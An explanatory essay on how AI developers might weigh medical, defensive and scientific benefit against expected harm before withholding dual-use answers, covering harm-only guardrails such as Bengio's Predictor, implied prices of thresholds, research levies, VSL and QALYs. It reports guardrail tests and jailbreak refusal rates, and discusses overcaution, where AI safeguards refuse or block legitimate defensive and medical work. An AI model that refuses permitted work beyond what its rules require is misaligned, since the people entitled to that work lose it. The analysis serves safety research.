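# Measuring medical, defensive and scientific benefit on the same scale as expected harm

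## What must be measured before an answer is withheld

Developers of AI systems have to decide which questions their systems will answer. The decision is easy for most questions but hard for dual-use information, which can serve medicine or defence and also a weapon or an attack. A *withholding rule* states when an AI system gives an answer (*release*) and when it declines to (*withholding*). Such a rule can be based on danger alone, or on danger weighed against the good the answer would do. The second kind needs a *common scale*, a single unit in which cures, better defences, new knowledge and possible deaths can all be added and subtracted. Economists, health officials and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a scale exists, mostly without AI in mind.

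*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and does not itself act on the world. A biologist studying a mosquito-borne virus might ask such a predictor how well an existing vaccine would work if the virus changed in a certain way. A vaccine maker could use the answer to design a better dose, and a health agency could use it to decide which variants to watch for. Virologists would learn something about immunity even if nobody applied the answer. But a person who wanted to start an outbreak would also learn which variant to seek.

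According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic's screening software flagged a request in May 2026 for its Claude model to write a grant proposal. The proposal concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a virus that causes severe pain and fever and has no licensed treatment. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), quoted by the news station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in all its biology cases because of what might follow, but this leaves open how much benefit the company was prepared to lose.

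Computer security has a clearer example, because a developer has published roughly which requests its model answers and which it refuses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the cyber capability level it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level to mean that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The version on general release reviews and patches code. It refuses more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program showing that attackers could use a flaw), according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

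Defenders write such programs too, to check that a flaw is real before they spend a week on it. OpenAI named proof-of-concept validation and malware analysis among the defensive work that it planned to open up in the following weeks through Daybreak, its access programme. *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, but did not estimate the loss. OpenAI did report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which probe whether users can get a model past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure how many attacks the refusals prevent or how many repairs they delay, and a rule that weighs benefit against harm needs both figures.

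### Expected harm is a change

Withholding can prevent only the harm that release would have added. Write p₁ for the probability of a harmful event if the system releases the answer, p₀ for its probability if the system withholds, and D for how bad the event would be. The *expected harm* of release is then

(p₁ − p₀) × D.

Subtracting the risk that remains if the system withholds the answer makes a large difference. Suppose the chance of a serious outbreak in the coming decade is 1 in 100 if the system withholds the answer and 1.0005 in 100 if it gives it. The answer adds five chances in a million, so attributing the whole risk to it would overstate its harm about 2,000 times. Warnings in the press are usually about the whole risk. For instance, in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety warned of a possible "societal-scale bioweapon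 incident in the next year". Even a precise version of that forecast would not show how much any one answer changes the risk.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also defines harm, for its predictor's guardrail, as a change relative to withholding the answer. Under this definition, if the answer is in every textbook, p₁ and p₀ are nearly equal, and withholding it prevents almost no harm. If defenders need the answer more than attackers do, p₁ may be lower than p₀, in which case withholding it does harm.

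The gap also depends on who asks. A rule covers everyone who sends the same question, so p₁ is in effect an average over vaccine researchers, students and the occasional person with bad intentions. Developers can split that average by vetting or flagging users, so that the same answer has a different p₁ for each group. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities.

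Developers can test a model's capability directly, but they have to estimate these probabilities. Without its production safeguards, Astra turned known flaws into working exploits in 42.4% of the tasks in a test called ExploitGym, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but p₁ − p₀ can't be calculated from those two percentages. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses the same problem in biology with a simple model for turning capability tests into estimates of risk. The model uses numbers from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable past events. Bioterrorist attacks are rare, so their frequency is hard to estimate.

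D also varies widely between events. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on commuter trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A pandemic could kill millions. When an answer bears on several possible events, the expected harm is the sum over all of them, each with its own rise in probability and its own D, and the rare, enormous events can easily make up most of the total.

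### The cost-benefit rule

Let B stand for the expected benefit of release, again compared with withholding. The cost-benefit rule is:

release if B > (p₁ − p₀) × D; otherwise withhold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outbreak would cause the loss of 10 million years of life and that the biologist's answer raises its probability by 5 in a million. The expected harm is 0.000005 × 10,000,000 = 50 life-years. If the benefits that anyone can count total 40 life-years, the system withholds the answer.

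The margin is thin. With B at 40 and D at 10 million, the two sides balance when the rise in probability is 40 ÷ 10,000,000, or 4 in a million. This is the *break-even value*, the size an uncertain quantity must reach for the verdict to change. An analyst who estimated the rise at 3 in a million would have released the answer. Probably no method in use could distinguish 3 in a million from 5, so in such cases the rule mostly helps to show where analysts disagree.

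The arithmetic went through because every quantity was already in life-years. Real benefits and harms do not arrive that way.

### What kind of number the rule needs

Which calculations make sense for a set of numbers depends on how much information they contain. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946.

On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers show only order. OpenAI's capability levels are ordinal: Critical is above High, but the labels do not specify how far above. Relabelling the steps 1, 2, 3 as 1, 10, 500 loses no information, because the order stays the same. It therefore makes sense to ask which of two items ranks higher, or which item is in the middle of a list, but sums, differences and averages are meaningless because they depend on the choice of labels.

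An *interval* scale also fixes the size of the gaps, though its zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, and the steps remain equal in Fahrenheit (50°, 68°, 86°). Differences and averages are therefore meaningful, but it is wrong to call 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C, because 68 is not twice 50.

A *ratio* scale, such as length, money or years of life, also has a true zero, so only the size of its unit is a matter of convention. People can add and subtract amounts on it, take percentages, and say that one amount is three times another.

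The cost-benefit rule is unreliable when the grades for benefit and harm only show order. If a panel grades an answer's benefit 4 and its harm 3 on scales from 1 to 5, the difference is positive and the system gives the answer. But another panel might label the same five steps of harm 1, 2, 6, 20 and 100. The harm then scores 6, the difference is minus 2, and the system withholds the answer, even though the virus is the same. Multiplying a grade by a probability fails for the same reason, because half the chance of a grade 4 harm is not equivalent to a grade 2 harm.

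Scoring benefit and harm on separate interval scales does not help much, because the decision can depend on where each scale's zero is set. Suppose benefit scores 40 and harm scores 50, so the system withholds the answer. If the benefit panel had set its zero at "no benefit" instead of "an ordinary useful answer", every benefit score would have been 20 points higher, and the system would have released the answer at 60 against 50.

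The rule sets the zero points, provided that its users follow the definitions. B and expected harm are both changes from withholding, so zero for either means that release makes no difference to it. For the same reason, a single interval scale for whole states of the world would be enough, if anyone had one. The rule uses only differences between states, and differences on an interval scale behave like ratio-scale quantities. For example, the gap from 10°C to 30°C is twice the gap from 10°C to 20°C, and it is still twice as large after conversion to Fahrenheit.

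When benefit and harm are measured in different ratio-scale units, subtracting one from the other requires an *exchange rate*, a figure for how much of one counts as equal to a given amount of the other. Someone has to choose that rate, and the choice can change the decision. Suppose the biologist's answer would save hospitals 3 million dollars, and compare that saving alone with the 50 life-years of expected harm. Using invented rates, at 50,000 dollars per life-year the saving is worth 60 life-years, so the system gives the answer. At 100,000 dollars per life-year it is worth 30, so the system withholds the answer.

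### Three benefits and their units

Medical benefit has the most obvious unit, years of life. If an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a better vaccine, and the vaccine would save 30,000 life-years, the expected benefit is 30 life-years. Both numbers are uncertain, but both are on a ratio scale, and their product can be compared directly with the life-years lost in an outbreak. Counting illness short of death also requires a convention for how bad a year in poor health is.

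The natural unit for defensive benefit is an attack or outbreak averted, and an answer usually averts only a small fraction of one. If the answer would help a health agency catch a natural outbreak early and so lower the chance of a 10-million-life-year disaster by 1 in a million, it averts a millionth of a disaster in expectation, or 10 life-years. If the defensive effect lowers the probability of the same event that misuse raises, p₁ − p₀ already includes it, and adding it to B counts it twice. Defenders also cannot directly observe the attacks they avert. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws, which the company said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. How many attacks that prevents depends on whether anyone would have found and used the flaws.

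Knowledge has no obvious unit. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The reduction of 54 is exact, but it does not measure how much good the proof does. Papers and citations can be counted, but they measure how active researchers are more than the value of what they find.

In the biologist's case, the 40 life-years in the earlier sum were 30 from the vaccine and 10 from early detection. The sum counted what virologists would learn about immunity as zero because nobody had a number for it. The answer fell 10 life-years short, so the verdict is wrong if that knowledge is worth more than 10 life-years. Much of the disagreement on this subject is about whether it even makes sense to value knowledge in life-years.

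There are four competing views. The first, which Bengio and colleagues build into their guardrail, is that the system should measure only harm and withhold an answer once harm reaches a limit, however large the benefit. Many health economists and regulators think that lives, health and money can share a unit. One such unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Another is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is estimated from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Some philosophers hold that certain values are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common unit, so no exchange rate between a proof and a life could be right. The fourth view is that reviewers should rate benefit and harm separately and judge the two ratings side by side, without subtracting one from the other.

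## The view that only harm should be measured

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues have turned the harm-only view into a design for an AI system called Scientist AI. They proposed it in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. A Scientist AI would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

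The system was intended as a research tool for scientists and as a guardrail that checks what another AI system is about to do or say. The guardrail would consider the plausible readings of a human-written safety rule, estimate the probability that an output would break at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability was above a threshold.

Bengio and his co-authors defended this caution with the precautionary principle. As they use it, when a harm would be very severe and its likelihood is unknown, people must evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. Others had already applied the principle to gain-of-function research in biology.

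### The withholding rule

The 2025 proposal contained no equations, but Bengio and colleagues gave an exact rule in July 2026. It relies on an AI called the Predictor. Before the system answers anything, people specify a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to people because it is a judgement about values. H has to be something that either happens or doesn't, such as "an engineered virus kills at least 10,000 people in the next ten years".

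For each question, the Predictor estimates p₁ and p₀, the probabilities of H with and without release. The rule compares the two in *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The system withholds the answer if

ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The authors don't give α a value. If it were 0.01, the system would withhold any answer that raised the odds of H by about 1% or more.

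For rare events, log-odds measure roughly proportional changes. A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, although the second adds a thousand times as much probability. The cost-benefit rule uses the plain difference p₁ − p₀, so the two rules can even rank two answers differently by danger.

The two rules can also disagree about the biologist's question. If the chance of an outbreak is already 1 in 100, the assumed rise in risk from answering her, 5 in a million, raises the log-odds by only about 0.0005. That is a twentieth of a threshold α of 0.01, so the harm-only system answers her, although the cost-benefit rule withheld the answer. How cautious a harm-only rule is depends entirely on its threshold.

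### What the rule leaves open

Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm across many questions in a way that makes H more likely. They exclude misuse by people who take an honest answer and do harm with it, which is the main worry about the biologist's question. A developer could still write H to include a deliberate attack and run the same comparison, but the theorem would not show that the resulting estimates were any good. Bengio and his co-authors also say that the theorem does not settle whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

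The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk, but they do not provide that analysis. Suppose a health agency asks during an epidemic which variant the current vaccine will fail to stop. If H is "an epidemic kills at least 10,000 people", a useful answer may lower p₁ below p₀, in which case the system releases it. If H is "a deliberate attack kills at least 10,000 people", the lives the answer would save in the epidemic do not affect the decision. The people who write H therefore also decide, perhaps without noticing, which benefits the system can take into account.

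A limit on each answer doesn't limit their combined effect, either. Suppose H has a baseline probability of 0.1% and the system releases 100 answers that each raise its log-odds by 0.0099, just under the threshold. If the effects add up, the probability of H rises to about 0.27%. The authors therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment. They mention a risk budget as one option, which the system would use up as it released answers.

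A risk budget makes it hard to keep benefit out of the decision. Once the total risk is fixed, answering an idle question leaves less of the budget for a vaccine researcher. The developer can serve people in the order they ask or decide whose question matters more.

Bengio has since described the guardrail in a way that allows for benefit. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, the Predictor would estimate an action's likely benefits and harms and the uncertainty about both. Explicit safety criteria would then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs further checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer fallback. For example, when an AI agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness, and the system compares these estimates with thresholds that people set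 in advance. Lu and Bengio don't say whether a high chance of repair could outweigh a high chance of interruption.

### The case for leaving benefit out

A developer who values benefit may still leave it out of the rule, for example because it is too hard to estimate. The dispute over bird flu research illustrates this difficulty. In 2012 several research groups made strains of H5N1 influenza that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that the study estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but described the benefits only in words.

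People who hold this view think harm is typically easier to estimate than benefit. For a laboratory accident to cause a pandemic, a known series of things has to go wrong, and analysts can estimate the chance of each from accident records and models of how disease spreads. With benefits, analysts often can't list the possible outcomes, and researchers do the work partly because they don't know what they will find. When scientists reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, a critic objected that they were promising vague future benefits. The scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic, but nobody could have included that in an estimate beforehand.

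This argument is weaker for AI answers than for laboratories. Gryphon Scientific did not quantify the risk from the information that the research would reveal, and information is all that an AI answer provides. Current AI models also predict harm poorly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on predicting whether an AI agent's actions would break safety rules. Because most actions in the test were harmless, models could score well on overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases. Their predictions also became less reliable the further ahead they had to predict. These were ordinary language models, not the Predictor that Bengio proposes, which so far exists only as a design.

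The argument from manipulation is harder to answer. The person asking usually supplies most of the information about what an answer is for, and an attacker can claim to be developing a vaccine. If a large benefit can outweigh a harm, the attacker gains by exaggerating the benefit. A harm-only rule removes that incentive. An attacker could still gain by lying, since a convincing story about a vaccine laboratory would also lower the Predictor's estimate of p₁, but promising a cure wouldn't get a request approved if it still looked dangerous.

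Leaving benefit out also gives people much less to specify. They have to describe only the one or few events they want to prevent, whereas weighing benefits would require them to describe everything worth having and set exchange rates between those things. Any mistake in that list would matter more as the system got better at finding high scores, because it would tend to pick answers whose benefit the list overstated. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of the harm H able to withstand that kind of optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values, but that their guardrail can work with an imperfect definition.

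A developer can withhold an answer today and release it next year, but can't take back an answer once it has spread. This is a good reason for delay when the evidence about harm is likely to improve and the benefit will still be available later, but not when patients will die in the meantime, because their deaths are just as irreversible.

### What caution cost in tests

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, August 2024) describes an early test of a guardrail that takes the most alarming view of the evidence. The test put guardrails on a program playing a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, the program chose one of ten options and received a reward, learning over time which options gave high rewards. If a reward went above a certain limit, the game "exploded" and ended. The most rewarding options were therefore the most dangerous, a design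 meant to imitate cases in which something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The cautious guardrail can be explained with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their views could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. The guardrail instead uses the estimate of the most worried member whose theory is still credible, and blocks an action if that member's estimated chance of harm is above a limit.

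The results then depend on which theories count as credible. With a wide range of theories, the guardrail tended to overestimate danger and rejected almost every action, so the program had few explosions and earned little. With only a few theories, the program took more risks and at first earned more. When the limit on harm was loose, explosions eventually became so frequent that earnings began to fall, because the games ended early. Some caution therefore increased earnings, but a great deal of caution eliminated nearly all of them. The paper lists overcaution first among its open problems and raises the question of whether it is possible to bound how much avoiding harm hampers a system.

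More recent tests on language models found smaller losses. Zhao and colleagues had a model predict the consequences of each action that an AI agent proposed, and blocked the action if the prediction looked unsafe. On a set of digital office tasks, all four agents' scores for following the safety rules rose, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for one agent, 4.7 for another and 1.2 for a third, and hardly changed for the fourth. The checks also made the agents use about 6.3 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), a rough measure of computation. On simulated household tasks, the agents used about 3.2 times as many tokens, and safety improved for some agents and got worse for others.

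The agent that lost 8.4 points of task completion gained 10.1 points of safety. Whether that was a good trade depends on the relative value of a point on each scale, which the scores don't measure.

### The price implied by a threshold

A developer that doesn't estimate benefits can still implicitly assign them a value. The following arithmetic is original, with illustrative inputs, and is not a result from Bengio et al.

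Suppose H is an event that kills 10,000 people, its baseline probability is 0.1%, and α is 0.01. At a VSL of $14.2 million, H costs $142 billion.

- Without the answer, the odds of H are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001001.
- An answer exactly at the threshold multiplies the odds by e^0.01, or about 1.01005, which makes them about 0.001011.
- Converted back, p₁ is about 0.00101004, so the probability has risen by about 1 in 100,000.
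- The expected harm is 0.00001004 × $142 billion, or about $1.4 million.

The system withholds this answer no matter how useful it is. A developer who weighed benefits would withhold it only if its benefit was $1.4 million or less. Adopting the system's rule for every question means acting as if no answer is worth more than about $1.4 million.

The harm-only rule also releases answers that do more harm than good. With a threshold of about $1.4 million, the system would release an answer with about $1.3 million of expected harm even if it only satisfied someone's idle curiosity. A cost-benefit rule would always lead to the same decisions only if every answer had a benefit of about $1.4 million, which is implausible when answers range from trivia to vaccine design.

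For small α, the implied price is roughly α × p₀ × (1 − p₀) × D, where D is the cost of the event. The table shows how the price changes with the baseline when α and D are fixed.

| Baseline probability of H | Rise in probability at the threshold | Expected deaths | Implied price of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | about $1,400 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | about $1.4 million |
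| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about $14 million |

The system will accept more extra harm from a single answer if the disaster is already more likely, or if it is more severe. Suppose H kills 10 million people instead of 10,000, with the baseline still at 0.1%. The rule has no term for severity, so the same α now implies a price of $1.4 billion. To keep the price at $1.4 million, the designers would have to make α a thousand times smaller, at 0.00001. They could do that only after estimating how bad the event would be and how likely it already is. They would also need some idea of what an answer is worth to choose $1.4 million over another price.

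Bengio and his co-authors could reply that α isn't meant as a price, since they describe it as a conservative margin for errors in the Predictor's estimates. That explains why designers would choose a low α, but any value they choose still determines how much benefit the system gives up. Philosophers disagree about whether a price implied in this way shows that the values share a scale. More immediately, a developer choosing α can use the calculation as a check. If $1.4 million seems absurdly low for a class of medical questions, α is too small for those questions or H is too broad.

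### Charging for harm

Farquhar and colleagues also want experts to estimate only harm, but they don't want a fixed limit. They argue that hard rules which ignore benefits may be too rigid, because more important research merits more risk. They would instead convert the estimated harm into a price and add it to the cost of the research. Whoever pays for the work then decides whether it is worth the full cost, and nobody has to calculate the benefit.

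In their first version, governments would require laboratories doing certain dangerous work to insure against the harm an accident could cause. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk, and could charge less to laboratories with better safety equipment. The law would probably have to make laboratories liable even when nobody could prove negligence. After poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government, farmers and consumers bore the costs.

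Nuclear power provides a precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the operators of private nuclear plants strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. But a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, and even the largest insurers could not pay for losses on that scale. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore expect that governments would have to cap liability, and reported in 2017 that no working market for this insurance existed.

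A cap on liability would make insurance premiums understate expected harm. If the law limited liability to $10 billion for the $142 billion event above, a fair premium for an answer at the threshold would be about $100,000, against $1.4 million of expected harm. The authors think that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. Insurance also suits accidents much better than misuse. If terrorists used something they had read in a published paper, a court might take years to decide whether the researchers were liable.

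The second version is a state levy. A public body would estimate the expected harm of a type of research, convert it into money using the value of a statistical life, and charge laboratories that amount. Nobody would have to prove afterwards who caused the harm, so the levy could cover deliberate misuse. The authors admit that misuse is particularly hard to model, that interested parties might pressure the regulator, and that some research might move to countries without a levy.

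Farquhar and his co-authors were writing about laboratories, but a regulator could charge for AI answers in the same way. The levy seems the better model because misuse is the larger worry. An answer exactly at the threshold would then cost $1.4 million. The levy would handle two cases better than the threshold does. A vaccine company that expected to earn $5 million from that answer would pay, whereas the harm-only system would refuse to answer. A curious student would not pay $1.3 million for an answer just below the threshold, which the harm-only system would give away.

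But payment shows only how much someone is willing and able to spend on an answer. An attacker funded by a government could also pay, while a small health agency might not be able to, even if the answer would save more lives there than anywhere else. Because expected harm is averaged over everyone who asks, honest users would also pay for the risk that dishonest ones create, unless the regulator charged vetted users less.

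The scheme works worst for knowledge that earns no revenue. Suppose a virologist wants the $1.4 million answer because it would explain something about immunity, and she plans to publish what she learns. Other researchers might together gain far more than $1.4 million from it over decades, but she can't collect any of that. If she has to pay the levy herself, she won't ask, and her refusal isn't evidence that the knowledge is worth less than the levy.

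Farquhar and his co-authors would have her funder pay the levy. Suppose her project costs $600,000 in salaries and equipment, and the levy raises the total to $2 million. A panel of scientists would then judge whether it is better than the other projects that $2 million could support, much as reviewers already do when they award grants. The panel wouldn't need to express the value of understanding immunity in dollars or life-years.

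However, the panel can only distribute the money it has. The levy is a new expense, so with a fixed budget it would reduce the amount of research. The paper suggests that governments could increase research funding to compensate, and argues that the public already provides a hidden subsidy because it pays for the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would still have to decide how large the increase should be, which depends on how much risk to the public is worth accepting for the sake of knowledge.

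## The view that lives, health and money can share one unit

A levy on dangerous research converts expected deaths into dollars, as did the calculation that found a price of about $1.4 million implied by a harm-only threshold. Both need a value of a statistical life (VSL). Defenders of such figures come mostly from welfare economics, which judges policies by how well off they leave people. They start from the observation that governments already trade lives against money, whether or not anyone writes down the rate.

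### Choices between risks happen anyway

Suppose a road improvement would save one pedestrian's life every year. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), in *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?*, asks whether the British government should pay £1 million for it, or £20 million, or £100 million. A government that would pay £1 million but not £100 million has valued those lives somewhere in between. OHE (2021), a British health-economics research group, calls it inevitable that officials put a money value on life and health, because so many programmes, from drugs to roads, affect both. Even leaving the risk out of the sum amounts to treating safety as worth nothing, according to HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising spending.

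A common unit also exposes inconsistent decisions. An AI system might withhold an answer about vaccines that would save 30 life-years but release one about pesticides that would save 5, when each would cause 10 life-years of expected harm. Swapping the two decisions would save 25 more life-years with no increase in expected harm. Seeing this requires counting both benefits in the same unit, but not putting a price on a life-year. Reviewers who worked from general impressions could easily miss it.

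A stated number also gives critics something to check. If a safety rule costs $100 million and prevents five deaths, it breaks even at a VSL of $20 million, and critics can ask whether that value is plausible. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* similarly argues that if the agency does not quantify the health benefits of cleaner air, its decisions will probably leave Americans worse off. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes the agency's move away from pricing those benefits as a sharp break with federal practice.

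### What a statistical life is

Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, the hazard will kill one of them. Each person would pay up to $1,420 to remove the risk.

- Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,420 = $14.2 million.
- Removing the risk prevents 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 expected death.
- The VSL is therefore $14.2 million.

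Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same result: $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million. This figure describes what people would pay for a small improvement in their own safety, not a sum anyone in the town has agreed to die for or a price anyone has put on a neighbour's life.

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, so people who would pay $1,420 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $2,840 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000. The department accepts that this fails once the payment takes up a large part of a person's income. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 100 risk would cost $142,000, which most people could not pay.

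A dangerous answer usually adds very little to any one person's risk, even when the event itself would be enormous. Suppose an answer raises the probability of an outbreak by 5 in a million, and the outbreak would kill 10,000 people in a country of 300 million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by about 1.7 in 10 billion. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, each would pay about a quarter of a cent to avoid that risk, or $710,000 in total. People could afford this, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence. A typical risk in the VSL literature is around 1 in 10,000, some 600,000 times larger, and nobody has observed what people pay to avoid risks this small.

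The Treasury's values are averages for small changes in risk across the population, and it does not intend them for emergencies or rescues. A health agency that asks for help during an epidemic is arguably facing an emergency.

### Evidence from wages and surveys

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the earnings lost when the person died. By that method a retired person's life is worth almost nothing, and most people care about their relatives for reasons other than income. Economists have since moved to willingness to pay, which they estimate from what people do or say they would do.

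The most widely cited evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a fatal accident, workers who take the riskier job accept the risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. No two real jobs are that similar, so economists use statistical models to separate the effect of risk from education, industry and other influences on pay. The US government now counts every fatal injury at work and sorts the deaths by both industry and occupation, which has improved the data. Some studies also follow the same people as they change jobs, so that differences between cautious and reckless workers do not distort the result.

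The method still assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and are free to choose them. *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that wage data cannot reveal the dollar value of a risk because people do not choose jobs in the way the method requires. Its writer still defends a fixed number of dollars per life as a baseline for allocating resources, and used one in a study of radon. If the post is right about wage data, $14.2 million is closer to a policy choice than to a measurement. There would still be a case for using one value consistently, but less reason to use that particular figure.

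Purchases provide a second kind of evidence. Economists have studied what people pay for safer cars, smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, though someone who buys an expensive helmet may just like how it looks.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can describe the risk exactly and vary it. But the answers are hypothetical, and they often don't rise in proportion to the risk. A person who would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 but only $600 to remove twice that risk has a VSL of $5 million by the first answer and $3 million by the second.

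The Department of Transportation convened five economists, who advised it to rely only on recent wage studies that used the improved data on deaths. The department found 15 and kept nine, whose estimates ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars and averaged $9.14 million. It excluded two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The exclusions may well have been sensible, since one author conceded that his own estimate was very high. But they mean that the official VSL depends partly on a prior judgment about which values are plausible.

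### Keeping the value up to date

The department updates its value for prices and incomes with this formula:

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real income now ÷ real income then)^ε.

The exponent ε is the *income elasticity*, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose 3.23% and real earnings 1.79%. With ε at 1.0, the 2015 VSL is $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or about $9.6 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million by the same procedure for analyses with 2025 as their base year.

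Choosing ε also required judgement. The department had used 0.55 until newer research suggested values between about 1.3 and 1.6. It then chose 1.0 because the literature seemed unsettled.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reaches nearly the same central value from a separate review of the research. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. In the earlier example, where the expected harm was a tenth of a death, that range would put the implied price of the threshold between about $0.7 million and $2.2 million.

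### Counting years and their quality

A value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same for every death and does not cover illness. Health services needed a unit for treatments that relieve pain or restore movement without saving anyone's life. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Two people who each gain one year at a weight of 0.5 gain one QALY between them.

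The weights come from the public. In Britain, patients fill in a questionnaire called EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each area has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A mathematical model called a value set then converts the answers into a single weight, according to NICE's *Better data for better decisions*.

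Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) built the current set, reported in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by interviewing 1,200 adults about 102 of those states. They used the time trade-off method, in which an interviewer might ask someone how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years with severe pain. If the answer is seven years, the weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the replies to estimate weights for the thousands of states that nobody rated. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE, the public body that judges which treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) should fund, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new weights.

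Once health states have weights, the gain from a treatment can be found by subtraction. Suppose a patient would live 10 more years at a weight of 0.6 with existing care, or 12 years at 0.8 with a new drug. Multiplying years by weight gives 6 quality-adjusted life years with existing care and 9.6 with the drug, a gain of 3.6.

- Existing care gives 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs.
- The drug gives 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 QALYs.
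- The gain is 3.6 QALYs.

If the drug costs £108,000 more than existing care, it costs £108,000 ÷ 3.6 = £30,000 per QALY gained. A NICE committee compares that figure with a range, which the government recently raised to £25,000–£35,000. At the top of the range, this drug could cost at most £126,000 more than existing care, so the range limits what a manufacturer can charge. NICE also considers how good the evidence is, and it can go up to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. In a real appraisal, the committee would also count later years a little less than earlier ones.

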